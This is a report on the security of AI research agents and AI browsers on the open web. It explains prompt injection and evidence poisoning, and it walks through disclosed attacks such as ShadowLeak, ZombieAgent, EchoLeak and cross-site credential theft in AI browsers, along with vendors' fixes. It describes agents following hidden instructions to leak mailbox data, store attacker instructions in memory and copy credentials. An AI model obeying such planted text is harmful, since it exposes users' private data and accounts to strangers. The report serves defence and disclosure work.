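# Cybersecurity of AI Research Agents on the Open Web

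## How research agents work and where an attacker can reach them

An AI research agent takes a question in ordinary language, plans how to investigate it, searches and reads the web over many rounds, and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one under the name "deep research". Each combines a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools for searching the web and opening pages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company's agent takes 5 to 30 minutes per task and can draw on hundreds of online sources.

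A research agent opens pages that the user will never see, by writers the user knows nothing about, and the user often takes the finished report as the answer. Anyone who can place content in the agent's search results can therefore influence that answer, as Luo, Chen and colleagues observe in *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a November survey from Peking University. Many agents can also open the user's mailbox, files or calendar through connectors, which are links to private sources, so an attacker could try to steal private data as well as distort the report.

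### One question, four stages

Suppose a homeowner asks a research agent whether a heat pump could keep a brick house from the 1930s warm through a cold winter, and what it would cost to run. Luo and colleagues divide the work that follows into planning, retrieval, the weighing of evidence and the writing of the report. (They list retrieval first, but an agent with a fresh question has to decide what to look for.)

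During planning, the agent splits the question into smaller ones: how well heat pumps work in frost, how much heat an old brick house loses, and what gas and electricity cost in the region. The agent, not the homeowner, then writes the search queries for each one.

Retrieval begins when the agent sends those queries to a search engine and opens the results it selects, such as a manufacturer's brochure, a government page on energy, a PDF of a field trial, or a forum thread in which owners compare their bills. The text of these pages goes directly into the model's context, which is the text the model uses to generate its next words. The agent can repeat this step tens or even hundreds of times in one session.

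Suppose the forum thread mentions radiators. Heat pumps run most efficiently with cooler water than a gas boiler supplies, so an old house may need larger radiators. The homeowner never asked about them, but the agent now searches for their size and price and finds pages that the original question would not have turned up. Planning and retrieval form a loop in which later searches depend on pages already read. Competent human researchers work the same way, and much of the product's value comes from this loop. It also gives whoever wrote an early page some control over what the agent opens later. Luo and colleagues note that an attacker's page need not match the user's question, as long as one of the agent's queries leads to it.

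The agent then has to weigh what it has found. The brochure lists a higher efficiency than the field trial measured, and two forum members disagree about noise. Most systems leave this to the model, which goes by a source's apparent authority, date and agreement with other sources. Agreement is weak evidence on the open web because one person can write several pages. When OpenAI launched its agent in February 2025, it conceded that the agent could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey its uncertainty, but it expected quick improvement. Luo and colleagues, writing 21 months later, treat what an agent believes as a separate point of failure from what it fetches.

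Finally, the agent writes a long report, divided into sections, with citations that make it look easy to check. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that the citations of AI search engines fully supported only about half of the sentences, though those systems are now old. Even a citation that fully supports a sentence shows only that the report agrees with its source, and the source may be false. A reader faced with dozens of citations is unlikely to open the one behind a false claim.

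### Two neighbouring kinds of system

Many companies run chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they answer from a fixed collection of documents, such as product manuals or staff rules. The chatbot typically searches the collection once, using the user's own question as the query, and gives a short answer. An attacker has to get a document into this curated collection to corrupt the answer. Researchers who study such attacks usually assume that the attacker knows the question in advance, and often that the attacker can inspect the search component.

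Neither assumption holds for a research agent, which rewrites its queries as it goes and relies on a commercial search engine. Many rounds of reading make the attack harder by diluting a single planted page, but if the page affects the agent's plan, its influence grows with each round.

Web agents, by contrast, operate websites for the user. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes a page through its underlying code and screenshots, reasons about how far the task has progressed, and then clicks a link, fills in a form or runs a search. It then observes the result and repeats the loop. Claude for Chrome, an add-on from the AI company Anthropic, is one example. An AI browser has such an agent built in, and the agent can act with the user's logged-in accounts. The main danger from a web agent is an unwanted action, such as a payment or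 a deleted file. A pure research agent mostly just reads, so the damage it does is in its report, where a false sub-conclusion can go unnoticed among many sound ones.

### Where an attacker can stand

A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties that have no reason to trust each other. Luo and colleagues find five in a research agent. One lies between the user and the agent, because the request itself may be malicious. The widest and most studied lies between the agent and the web, because the agent controls neither what pages contain nor how search engines rank them. Another lies at the search service, where an advertiser or a tampered search tool can insert results and the provider can see every query.

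The fourth boundary is less obvious because it is inside the agent, where its assessment of evidence feeds back into planning. In the example, a stranger's remark about radiators crossed this boundary and became a reason for new searches. When several agents work together, the boundary also covers the tasks they give each other and any memory they share. The fifth boundary is between the report and the person or other AI system that relies on it.

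The survey also grades attackers by what they can do. The right-hand column gives an example from the heat-pump question for each grade that fits it.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing; there is no attacker | The agent cites a field trial that does not exist |
| C1 | Publish pages | A seller sets up a site with made-up test results |
| C2 | Edit existing pages that belong to others | Someone adds a comment to a popular forum thread |
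| C3 | Control a result slot | A tampered search tool adds an entry to every list of results |
| C4 | Submit requests | A malicious user presents a harmful request as academic research |
| C5 | Watch queries or network traffic | A search provider infers a household's finances from the agent's queries |
| C6 | Control a supplier | The operator of a page-fetching service alters what the agent receives |

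Luo and colleagues rank these levels from weakest to strongest, but the order is only approximate. For example, a forum member with an ordinary account (C2) may well be able to change the report, while someone who only watches queries (C5) cannot. C0 is included because an invented reference misleads a reader just as a planted one does, and some of the same checks catch both.

Attackers' goals vary too. Some want to slant a conclusion or raise a product's ranking. Others want harmful material, private data or control of the agent's tools. An attacker can also run up the user's bill by trapping the agent in a loop.

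What an attacker knows matters as much as where they can reach the agent. A realistic attacker usually doesn't know the user's queries, the model or its instructions. Experiments differ in how much of this information they give the attacker, which affects the attack success rate (the share of test runs in which an attack achieves its stated goal). Luo and colleagues warn that success rates from different papers are not comparable unless researchers state what their attacker could do and what the attacker knew.

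### Planted instructions and planted evidence

A prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent obeys as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, the forum thread on heat pumps could contain an instruction for any AI system reading the page to drop its task and look through the user's mailbox, written in white on a white background so that human visitors don't notice it. If an agent follows that instruction, the prompt injection has succeeded. The attack does not depend on the thread's subject.

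In evidence poisoning, the attacker plants misleading evidence rather than instructions. For example, the attacker publishes a neat table of made-up winter tests in which one brand of heat pump fails below freezing. The agent finds the table, judges it relevant, cites it and advises against the brand. It has followed its user's wishes throughout but still reached a false conclusion. True statements can also slant a report if the attacker chooses them well. Luo and colleagues tested an attack of this family, using an invented measure for comparing products.

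Models follow planted instructions because they cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison explains that the user's request and the contents of a web page end up in one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Willison was among those to coin the term "prompt injection" in 2022. He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which data typed into a website reaches the database as a command. He distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is normally the victim, from jailbreaking, in which the user gets the model to do something its makers forbid.

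A wrong answer alone does not show which of the two attacks occurred, since a hidden instruction can also produce one, as OpenAI notes in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The attacks differ in what a defender can look for. A filter that searches for commands might catch the white letters but will find nothing in the table of invented tests. Luo and colleagues conclude that securing research agents is more a problem of judging credibility than a special case of prompt injection. That seems right for the agent's report, but the hidden instruction remains the more direct threat to the mailbox.

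### The lethal trifecta

Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Suppose the homeowner has received three quotes from installers by email and asks the agent to compare them with typical prices. The agent opens the private mailbox and reads web pages about prices, one of which contains a hidden instruction to collect personal details. Because the agent can also contact other computers, it could send those details out, a step known as exfiltration.

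The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. Without the mailbox, there is nothing worth taking. If the agent reads only text from people the user trusts, no stranger can plant the instruction. If the agent has no way to send data out, it may obey the instruction, but the data stays where it is. Blocking every way out is hard, because almost any tool that makes a web request can send data, even one that only loads an image. Willison listed fourteen products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025, in which he had seen such a weakness. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the particular way out.

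In June 2026, Willison (2026) judged that the route for sending data out was the easiest of the three to restrict without making a system far less useful. He was welcoming the wider release of Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts this route, which OpenAI describes in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). With the setting on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also makes ChatGPT much less useful for research, because it limits or turns off live web access, connectors and deep research. An instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still affect a response's accuracy, according to OpenAI's help page, which Willison quotes.

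Whether the "lethal trifecta" is still lethal is now in dispute. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Trajectory Labs, an outside tester it had commissioned, tried 720 times to make three Claude models follow planted instructions and never succeeded. The models were running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Willison, who had earlier called a 95% catch rate a failing grade in web security, wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. The result is impressive, but it covers only 72 scenarios and a coding agent, and a research agent reads far more pages written by strangers.

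### From reading to acting

At its launch on 2 February 2025, OpenAI's deep research could reach only the open web and files that the user uploaded. Operator, a separate agent, could scroll, click and type on websites but could not write a detailed report. OpenAI merged the two on 17 July 2025, which put all three parts of the trifecta in one research product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the combined agent could use two kinds of browser, a terminal for running code, connectors to services such as Gmail, and any website on which the user had logged in.

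OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that prompt injection could do more harm than in its earlier products because the agent had more tools available at once. The company turned off ChatGPT's memory in the agent at launch to prevent attackers from extracting it. In tests without the product's other safeguards, the model ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions in the visual browser. It resisted only 67% of attacks that required it to retrieve sensitive data before sending it out, compared with 75% for the version of Operator that ran on OpenAI's o3 model.

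AI browsers came next, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that by December OpenAI was telling users that some attacks on Atlas would probably never go away. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. In February 2026, deep research gained the ability to connect to any app and an option to restrict its searches to trusted sites. Lockdown Mode followed three days later.

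Current products can do much more. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work in July 2026 in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, and began retiring Atlas as a separate browser at the same time. ChatGPT Work can spend hours on a project, gathering material from the user's apps and the web and turning it into documents or spreadsheets. On a desktop computer, it can also click and type in other programs, and it can run on a schedule while the user is away. Anthropic had released its own general agent, Claude Cowork, in January.

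Dots, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, act without waiting for a request. On 2 December the company extended them to its Plus subscribers worldwide. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot detects that the price of a television the user bought has dropped, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager.

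Much of the protection in these products depends on the user approving important steps. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026 and Willison summarises, 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that at one point asked permission to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. People who approve a command every few minutes stop reading the requests, so the figure may overstate the danger for a rare event like a purchase, though probably not for an agent that asks all day.

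OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. In 2025, Willison called email a perfect source of untrusted content because an attacker can write directly to the agent.

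## ShadowLeak: an email that made ChatGPT's research agent leak a mailbox

In June 2025, researchers at the security company Radware showed that a single email could make ChatGPT's deep research agent leak data from a connected Gmail account. The email contained hidden instructions. When the user asked the agent to research the mailbox, it took an employee's name and address from another message and sent them to an outside server. Radware named the attack ShadowLeak. It is called a "zero-click" attack because the user never had to open the hostile email or click a link.

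Radware had a reason to stress the danger, because it sells security products and, in its accounts of ShadowLeak, promotes one for protecting AI agents. But OpenAI confirmed the report and fixed the weakness, so the basic finding does not rest on Radware's word alone.

### What Radware tested

According to Radware's technical account, *ShadowLeak*, the attack required the user to have both the Gmail connector and web browsing switched on. That combination put Willison's lethal trifecta in one product. The mailbox also had to contain something worth stealing, and the user had to request research that led the agent to the attacker's message. Someone who never ran deep research on their mail was therefore not exposed. In its test, Radware asked for deep research on that day's emails about a new employee, so a hostile message from the previous week would probably have gone unread.

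Radware reports that the final version of its email succeeded in 100% of repeated tests. Its advisory of 18 September, *ShadowLeak* (2025), reports that a simpler version worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports a 50% success rate for what appears to be the same attack. Different versions of the email may explain part of the gap, but the one OpenAI reproduces looks like Radware's later version. Neither company gives the number of runs. Even a 50% success rate would be enough for an attacker, who can send the same email to thousands of people at almost no cost.

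Radware reported the weakness on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform that passes reports from outside researchers to companies, and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August without telling Radware. On 3 September, OpenAI acknowledged the weakness and marked it as resolved. Radware then published its findings.

### Did anyone use it?

There is no confirmed case of a criminal using ShadowLeak. A Radware spokesperson said the company had not seen anyone exploit it, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), a review of evidence up to August 2026, also treats it as a demonstration rather than evidence of a campaign against real victims.

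Radware's technical accounts of ShadowLeak and a later version of the attack, ZombieAgent, describe only demonstrations, but some public records give a different impression. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft*, classes ShadowLeak as an incident but notes that nobody had confirmed any exploitation. Another AI-generated entry, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), states that ZombieAgent had already led to thefts. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *A 'Zombie' AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* that Pascal Geenens of Radware also said attackers were already exploiting the blind spot such agents create.

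The lack of known victims is weaker evidence that the attack was never used than it would be for most attacks, because a victim would have had almost no way to notice. OpenAI was in the best position to search for earlier uses. In the statement The Record printed, its spokesperson confirmed receiving the report but did not say whether the company had looked.

### Why the victim's company could not see the leak

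A web address can carry data as well as a destination. If a web address includes a homeowner's postcode, the server receives the postcode as soon as anyone requests the page, even if the page is empty. Many attacks on AI assistants have sent out data this way, though they differ in which computer makes the request.

In earlier attacks, the user's own browser or app usually sent out the data. The assistant included an image in its reply, and the browser or app automatically fetched the image from an address that contained private data. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, reported this weakness to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, as he recalls in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on his blog, Embrace The Red.

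EchoLeak, a flaw that the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, used this route. Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's mail and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak* how an outsider's email could lead Copilot to put internal information in the address of an image, which the employee's app then loaded. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, but the request passed through an approved Microsoft service. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both disclosed it in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

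Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack that used hidden instructions in a document that a user uploaded to ChatGPT. ChatGPT then searched the user's connected Google Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to services, and leaked them through an image it displayed. OpenAI already checked image addresses at the time, but researchers at Zenity, a security company, got past the check.

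In ShadowLeak, the agent's browsing tool opened the outside address itself from OpenAI's servers, so the attack needed no image. A company can inspect traffic leaving its network, install monitoring software on staff computers and restrict what their browsers load, but these measures do not cover a request from OpenAI's data centre to an outside server. The company's equipment would have recorded ordinary ChatGPT use, and the employee would have seen nothing suspicious on screen. Radware also found that the agent could send data to any address, whereas ChatGPT displayed images only from a limited set of sites.

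Radware calls such a leak nearly impossible for the affected organisation to detect. That is fair if the organisation relies only on its own equipment, but OpenAI can keep records of what its agent does. When Rehberger tested deep research in 2025, a side panel showed which tools the agent was using and roughly what data it sent to them. Today, a finished report comes with an activity history, and business customers can retrieve details of deep research activity from OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. A customer investigating a leak therefore depends on OpenAI's records and on someone checking them.

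Radware recommends removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but considers this far less effective than continuously comparing the agent's actions with the user's request. Radware was advertising a product similar to this second recommendation. OpenAI is also sceptical of filters that try to separate hostile text from harmless text. It says they usually miss well-developed attacks because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

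### The same exposure through other connectors

Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak only through Gmail, but the attack did not depend on anything specific to email, because whatever a connector returns becomes text in the model's context. Radware lists shared files on Google Drive or Dropbox, calendar invitations, Teams messages and GitHub bug reports as other possible routes for hidden instructions. Some of these are easier for a stranger to use, since anyone can send a calendar invitation but a company's internal chat is normally open only to staff and invited guests.

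The instructions and the stolen data can also come from different places. In Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, Rehberger connected ChatGPT's deep research to Linear, a service software teams use to track their work, and to a server he had built to log everything the agent sent it. Following planted instructions, ChatGPT collected details of an internal service and its login credentials from several Linear tickets and sent them to his server in a single query.

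OpenAI had tried to limit the danger of such home-made connectors by allowing only two functions, searching and fetching. This prevents the agent from deleting or changing anything, but the agent can still send data in a search query to whoever runs the search. Rehberger concluded that there is no trust boundary between the sources in a research session, so data from any of them can reach any other. One ticket also happened to contain an instruction he had written months earlier to test a different company's agent, and ChatGPT apparently began looking for a way to post a message on Slack.

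As of December 2026, deep research can read from connected apps but not write to them. This prevents some kinds of damage, but ShadowLeak only required the agent to read emails and then open a web page. Deep research now has automatic access to eligible apps, subject to the user's permissions and any workspace settings, so users may expose a source without choosing it for the task. Users can restrict the agent to websites they name, which should also limit where data can go. They can also review the research plan before the agent starts, but the plan would look normal because the agent has not yet read the hostile email.

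### ZombieAgent and the limits of the first repair

OpenAI's first repair targeted how the stolen data got out. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT would now open a web address only in the exact form it had received. That stopped ShadowLeak, which needed the agent to add the data to the address.

The fix did not work for long. On 26 September 2025, Zvika Babo, one of the researchers behind ShadowLeak, reported a way to get data out without changing any address. Three days later he sent OpenAI's reporting platform an improved version that he said always worked. The platform reproduced the attack the next day, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Radware (2026) announced the attack on 8 January under the name ZombieAgent.

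ZombieAgent could also outlast a single conversation. ChatGPT has a memory feature that stores facts about the user for later chats. In Radware's demonstration, a user shared one malicious file with ChatGPT, which then stored the attacker's instructions in its memory. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in new chats. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by restricting the use of memory together with connectors, but Radware found a gap. Babo also demonstrated how the attack could spread by using addresses from one victim's inbox to find the next victims.

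In another demonstration, Radware altered the medical history in a user's stored memories, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. This attack doesn't require any data to leave, so a defence that only monitors outgoing requests would miss it.

To stop ZombieAgent, OpenAI now generally prevents ChatGPT from opening links from emails unless they appear in a well-known public index of the web, as Goodin (2026) reported for Ars Technica in *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. The earlier restriction depended on how ChatGPT had obtained the address.

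### Checking links before the agent opens them

OpenAI explained this approach on 28 January 2026 in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. It runs a crawler, a program that records public web addresses much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent opens an address, ChatGPT looks for that exact address in the crawler's records. If it is there, the agent can open it automatically. If not, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and asks for approval.

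Suppose the homeowner's agent tries to open a government guide to heat pumps. The crawler has probably recorded the guide's address, so the agent can proceed. The crawler would almost certainly not have recorded an address that contains the homeowner's name and the amount of an installer's quote, because nobody could have published it before the agent read the mailbox. The agent would then have to use another page or ask the homeowner for permission.

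OpenAI rejected a simpler rule that would allow only well-known sites, because many reputable sites can forward a visitor to another address, which lets an attacker route data through them. A short list of approved sites would also produce constant warnings, which users would soon click through. The new system still has this problem with sites that ask OpenAI not to catalogue them. ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link to those sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*.

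In March 2026, OpenAI said that this mechanism, which it calls Safe Url, also covers searches and page visits in deep research. OpenAI described it as a second line of defence, because most attempts to steal data fail when the model refuses, as it was trained to do. If the model is deceived, Safe Url is meant to detect when information from the conversation is about to reach a third party. OpenAI compares this to a company that caps the refunds its customer service staff can give because some customers will always fool them. Other researchers pursue the same aim by redesigning the agent so that text from strangers cannot determine its actions.

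The link check is meant only to stop data from leaking unnoticed through a web address. OpenAI says the check does not guarantee that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions. A deceived agent could still write a false report, and the altered medical history would still be in ChatGPT's memory.

Rehberger called the check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. Small amounts of information can still leak through addresses that are already public, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper. He also pointed out that every team at OpenAI has to build the check into its product. An earlier version, introduced in December 2023, was at one point missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps.

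### What Lockdown Mode turns off

ShadowLeak could not occur in Lockdown Mode, because the setting turns off deep research. It also turns off agent mode and stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web, which blocks the route AgentFlayer used. OpenAI intends the setting for people such as executives and security staff at prominent organisations, and says most users do not need it. Those who turn it on have to give up an agent that can research their mail, though they may be the people with the most use for one.

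OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists several gaps in the setting. In workspaces managed by an organisation, it does not automatically switch off every connected app. Administrators must decide which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI advises against allowing any action whose effects an outsider might be able to see. The setting does not restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Users of personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which could be the one where they want to research their mailbox.

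Lockdown Mode also leaves ChatGPT's memory unchanged, so any instructions an attacker had stored there could presumably still affect answers. OpenAI expects the setting to reduce the risk of data theft substantially but does not guarantee protection, because data could still leak through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

OpenAI marks some of the connected features "Elevated Risk" for people who keep them on. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the label means that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the feature's risks, most commonly prompt injection. OpenAI's standard warranties for generally available services do not cover these features.

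## Seven AI browsers tested against the rule that keeps websites apart

ShadowLeak needed a connector to reach the victim's mailbox. An AI browser doesn't need one, because its agent works in the program where the user already reads mail, shops and banks. Browsers keep those sites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy. In early 2026, two security researchers at the University of Washington tested how seven AI browsers handle it. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) reports that in four of the seven, an attacker who hijacked the agent could use it to get around the rule. The researchers carried out a complete attack only on ChatGPT Atlas.

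### What the same-origin policy does

Suppose the homeowner has a bank's website open in one tab and the heat-pump forum in another. Web pages contain code that runs on the visitor's computer when the page loads. Without protection, the forum's code could read the bank balance in the other tab. The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, prevents this. A page's origin is roughly the website it came from, and the browser doesn't let code from one origin read or change anything that belongs to another, including cookies, the small files that keep the homeowner logged in to the bank.

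The rule also applies within a single tab. Many pages contain a frame that displays content from a different site, often an advertisement. The rule prevents the page and the advertisement from reading each other's content.

The policy restricts websites but not users, so the browser will not stop the homeowner from copying an account number from the bank's page and pasting it into the forum. An agent operating the browser for the homeowner can do the same. The agent also keeps a record of the user's instructions and of what it has seen at each step, which *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) calls an interaction history. Text from one site is therefore still in the model's context when the agent moves to the next.

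If the agent obeys a prompt injection on the forum, it could read the balance on the bank's page and type it into a form on the forum. The browser wouldn't block this, because the forum's own code never accesses the bank's page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that the same-origin policy in such a browser is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

### How the researchers tested the browsers

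Roesner and Kohlbrenner built harmless test pages about a fictional woman called Alice. They wrote on one page that she liked cats, and in a frame on that page, loaded from a different site, that she liked horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice liked. An agent that mentioned horses had read the frame. They used similar pages to check whether the agents could read other tabs, hidden text and passwords, and whether they would type into a form.

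The researchers ran the tests by hand on a Mac, using the latest stable version of each product. If an agent did something once, they counted it as able to do so. If it refused or failed, they repeated the attempt at least three times in a new chat. A "no" in their results could therefore mean either that the agent had no means to do something or that its model declined. They tested Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, the setting in which it operates websites itself.

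| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Atlas without Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
| Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
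| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |

An attacker needs an agent that can both read another site's content and do something with it. Atlas in Agent Mode, Comet, Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome could do both. The weakness was mostly in frames rather than tabs. Only Copilot freely read tabs from other sites, but it could not type into a page.

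In the attack on Atlas, the agent summarised a page, including the contents of a frame from another site, and entered the summary into a form that sent it to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, with a malicious frame used to steal data from the page around it. This second version is more worrying because sites that hold private data usually block other sites from embedding them, whereas many pages carry third-party advertisements.

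The researchers' simple injection did not work on the other three products, Claude, Comet and Gemini, which did not follow the instructions embedded in the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try to write a better one because they wanted to know how much damage a successful injection could do. Their results for these three products therefore describe what would happen if the model failed and do not estimate how often it fails.

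### Why the simpler designs did better

Firefox gave its agent the least access. The agent received a page's text only when the user pressed a button to summarise it, and the text left out any frames. The user could see exactly what Firefox had sent. A hostile advertisement could not make this agent read the page around it, because the agent could neither fetch the page nor send anything back. Copilot did not appear to detect any frames on the test page. Such limits on access do not depend on the model's judgement, but they leave the agent able to do little more than summarise.

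Claude for Chrome was at the other extreme. It is a browser extension with permission to access every site. It could run its own code inside any page or frame, which no other agent in the study did. Like Atlas in Agent Mode, it could also read passwords displayed as dots. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's strongest warning to users is against Claude for Chrome. They tested it with "Act without asking" switched on, a setting that lets Claude carry out its plans without seeking approval for each one. Even so, when they put instructions in a frame telling Claude to alter the surrounding page, Claude asked for confirmation first.

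An agent's memory can also carry material between sites, and an attacker doesn't need a prompt injection to exploit this. Near the end of the experiments, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, gathered from earlier chats and pages. If one of those pages had been hostile, its false claim would have been added to the list. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a fake bank website with a false phone number. The agent might identify the site as a fraud at the time, but give the user the number weeks later without linking it to the fraudulent site. This delayed form of evidence poisoning could also affect Atlas and Gemini.

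### How the vendors replied

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave all seven companies more than 60 days' notice. Google, Microsoft and Brave sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, did not reply. Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared, but the University of Washington later listed it among the companies that had declined.

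OpenAI's objection has some merit. The injection used on Atlas was simplified, and a company that receives many reports will prioritize working attacks. But OpenAI had already said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. If so, it matters a good deal what a successful injection can reach, which is what the study measured.

Microsoft partly funded the research through gifts, and its browser was among the safer ones. However, the results are mostly simple observations and the test pages are public, so a rival could check them. An outside security company, Trail of Bits, had raised the same problem in January. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the company's working attacks that stole data across sites. It names no products because the vendors concerned declined to coordinate publication with the researchers.

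### LayerX: six agents that gave away credentials

LayerX, a browser security company, demonstrated the injection that was missing from the Washington study. It made a web page that convinced agents they were playing a game in which the normal rules did not apply. All six browsers it tested (Atlas, Comet, Claude for Chrome and the smaller Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) copied login credentials from a code repository where the user was logged in and gave them to the page. The credentials were in a harmless file that LayerX had set up for the test, and the user had asked the agent to play the game.

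LayerX does not give the number of attempts, so "six out of six" means that the attack worked at least once on each product. The agents went to the other site themselves and didn't need to read a frame or a second tab, so a browser that only hid frames from its agent would not have stopped the theft.

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the results on 24 June. LayerX had first reported the problem to vendors the previous October. According to LayerX, only OpenAI fixed it. Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never answered. OpenAI began to retire Atlas, the browser it had fixed, the following month.

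### Other extensions that borrow the agent

An attacker can also target the software that sends the model instructions, rather than the model itself. Claude for Chrome accepts certain requests from Anthropic's website, claude.ai. In April 2026, LayerX showed that another extension could exploit this to send Claude any instruction, a flaw it named ClaudeBleed. In May, Anthropic limited such requests to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

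Manifold Security, another security company, then found that Claude for Chrome did not check whether the user or another extension had started one of these tasks. The Hacker News (2026) examined the version of 7 July and confirmed the flaw. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but with "Act without asking" on, Claude started without approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the first case and 9.6 in the second.

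The danger is narrower than those scores suggest. The victim must already have installed a hostile extension that can run code on claude.ai. The flaw helps an extension that has access to claude.ai but not Gmail, since one with access to every site could read the victim's mail without Claude. Manifold also showed only that it could start a task, not that it could obtain the mail Claude reads.

Anthropic's handling of the report is harder to defend. Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem in an internal report on ClaudeBleed. It marked the internal report as resolved before 9 June, but the same code was still in the extension eight versions later, and Anthropic had not patched it as of 14 July.

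In September, Forever Security announced a broader attack of this kind, called BragJack. Each browser's agent accepts commands from one trusted web page run by its maker. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), an extension with two common permissions could take over that page and send its own commands. It could direct the agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome. In Chrome, it could read files on the computer and switch on the camera and microphone, but could not direct the agent. Comet was the worst affected, because the extension could also read local files and the browsing history.

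These were demonstrations, and again the victim had to be running the attacker's extension. Google had fixed the Chrome flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge on 2 July. Forever Security is the only source for the findings on the other three products, although it lists payments for its reports from all five makers, ranging from $600 for Claude to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet.

Training a model to resist hidden instructions does not protect it against a forged order that appears to come from its developer. Manifold got the same result whichever Claude model the extension used.

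### The US government's test of ChatGPT Agent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced AI systems, had already combined the two approaches in 2025. It found conventional software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, the OpenAI product that merged deep research with Operator. OpenAI's security protections stood in the way of exploiting the flaws, but CAISI got past them by also hijacking the agent. The full attack succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws.

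OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, a far better response than most of the reports above received. However, CAISI was working with OpenAI by agreement, and an independent researcher may wait longer. The case also shows why a company should not dismiss a flaw in either the software or the model's safeguards because the other seems to cover it.

### Are these browsers ready for the public?

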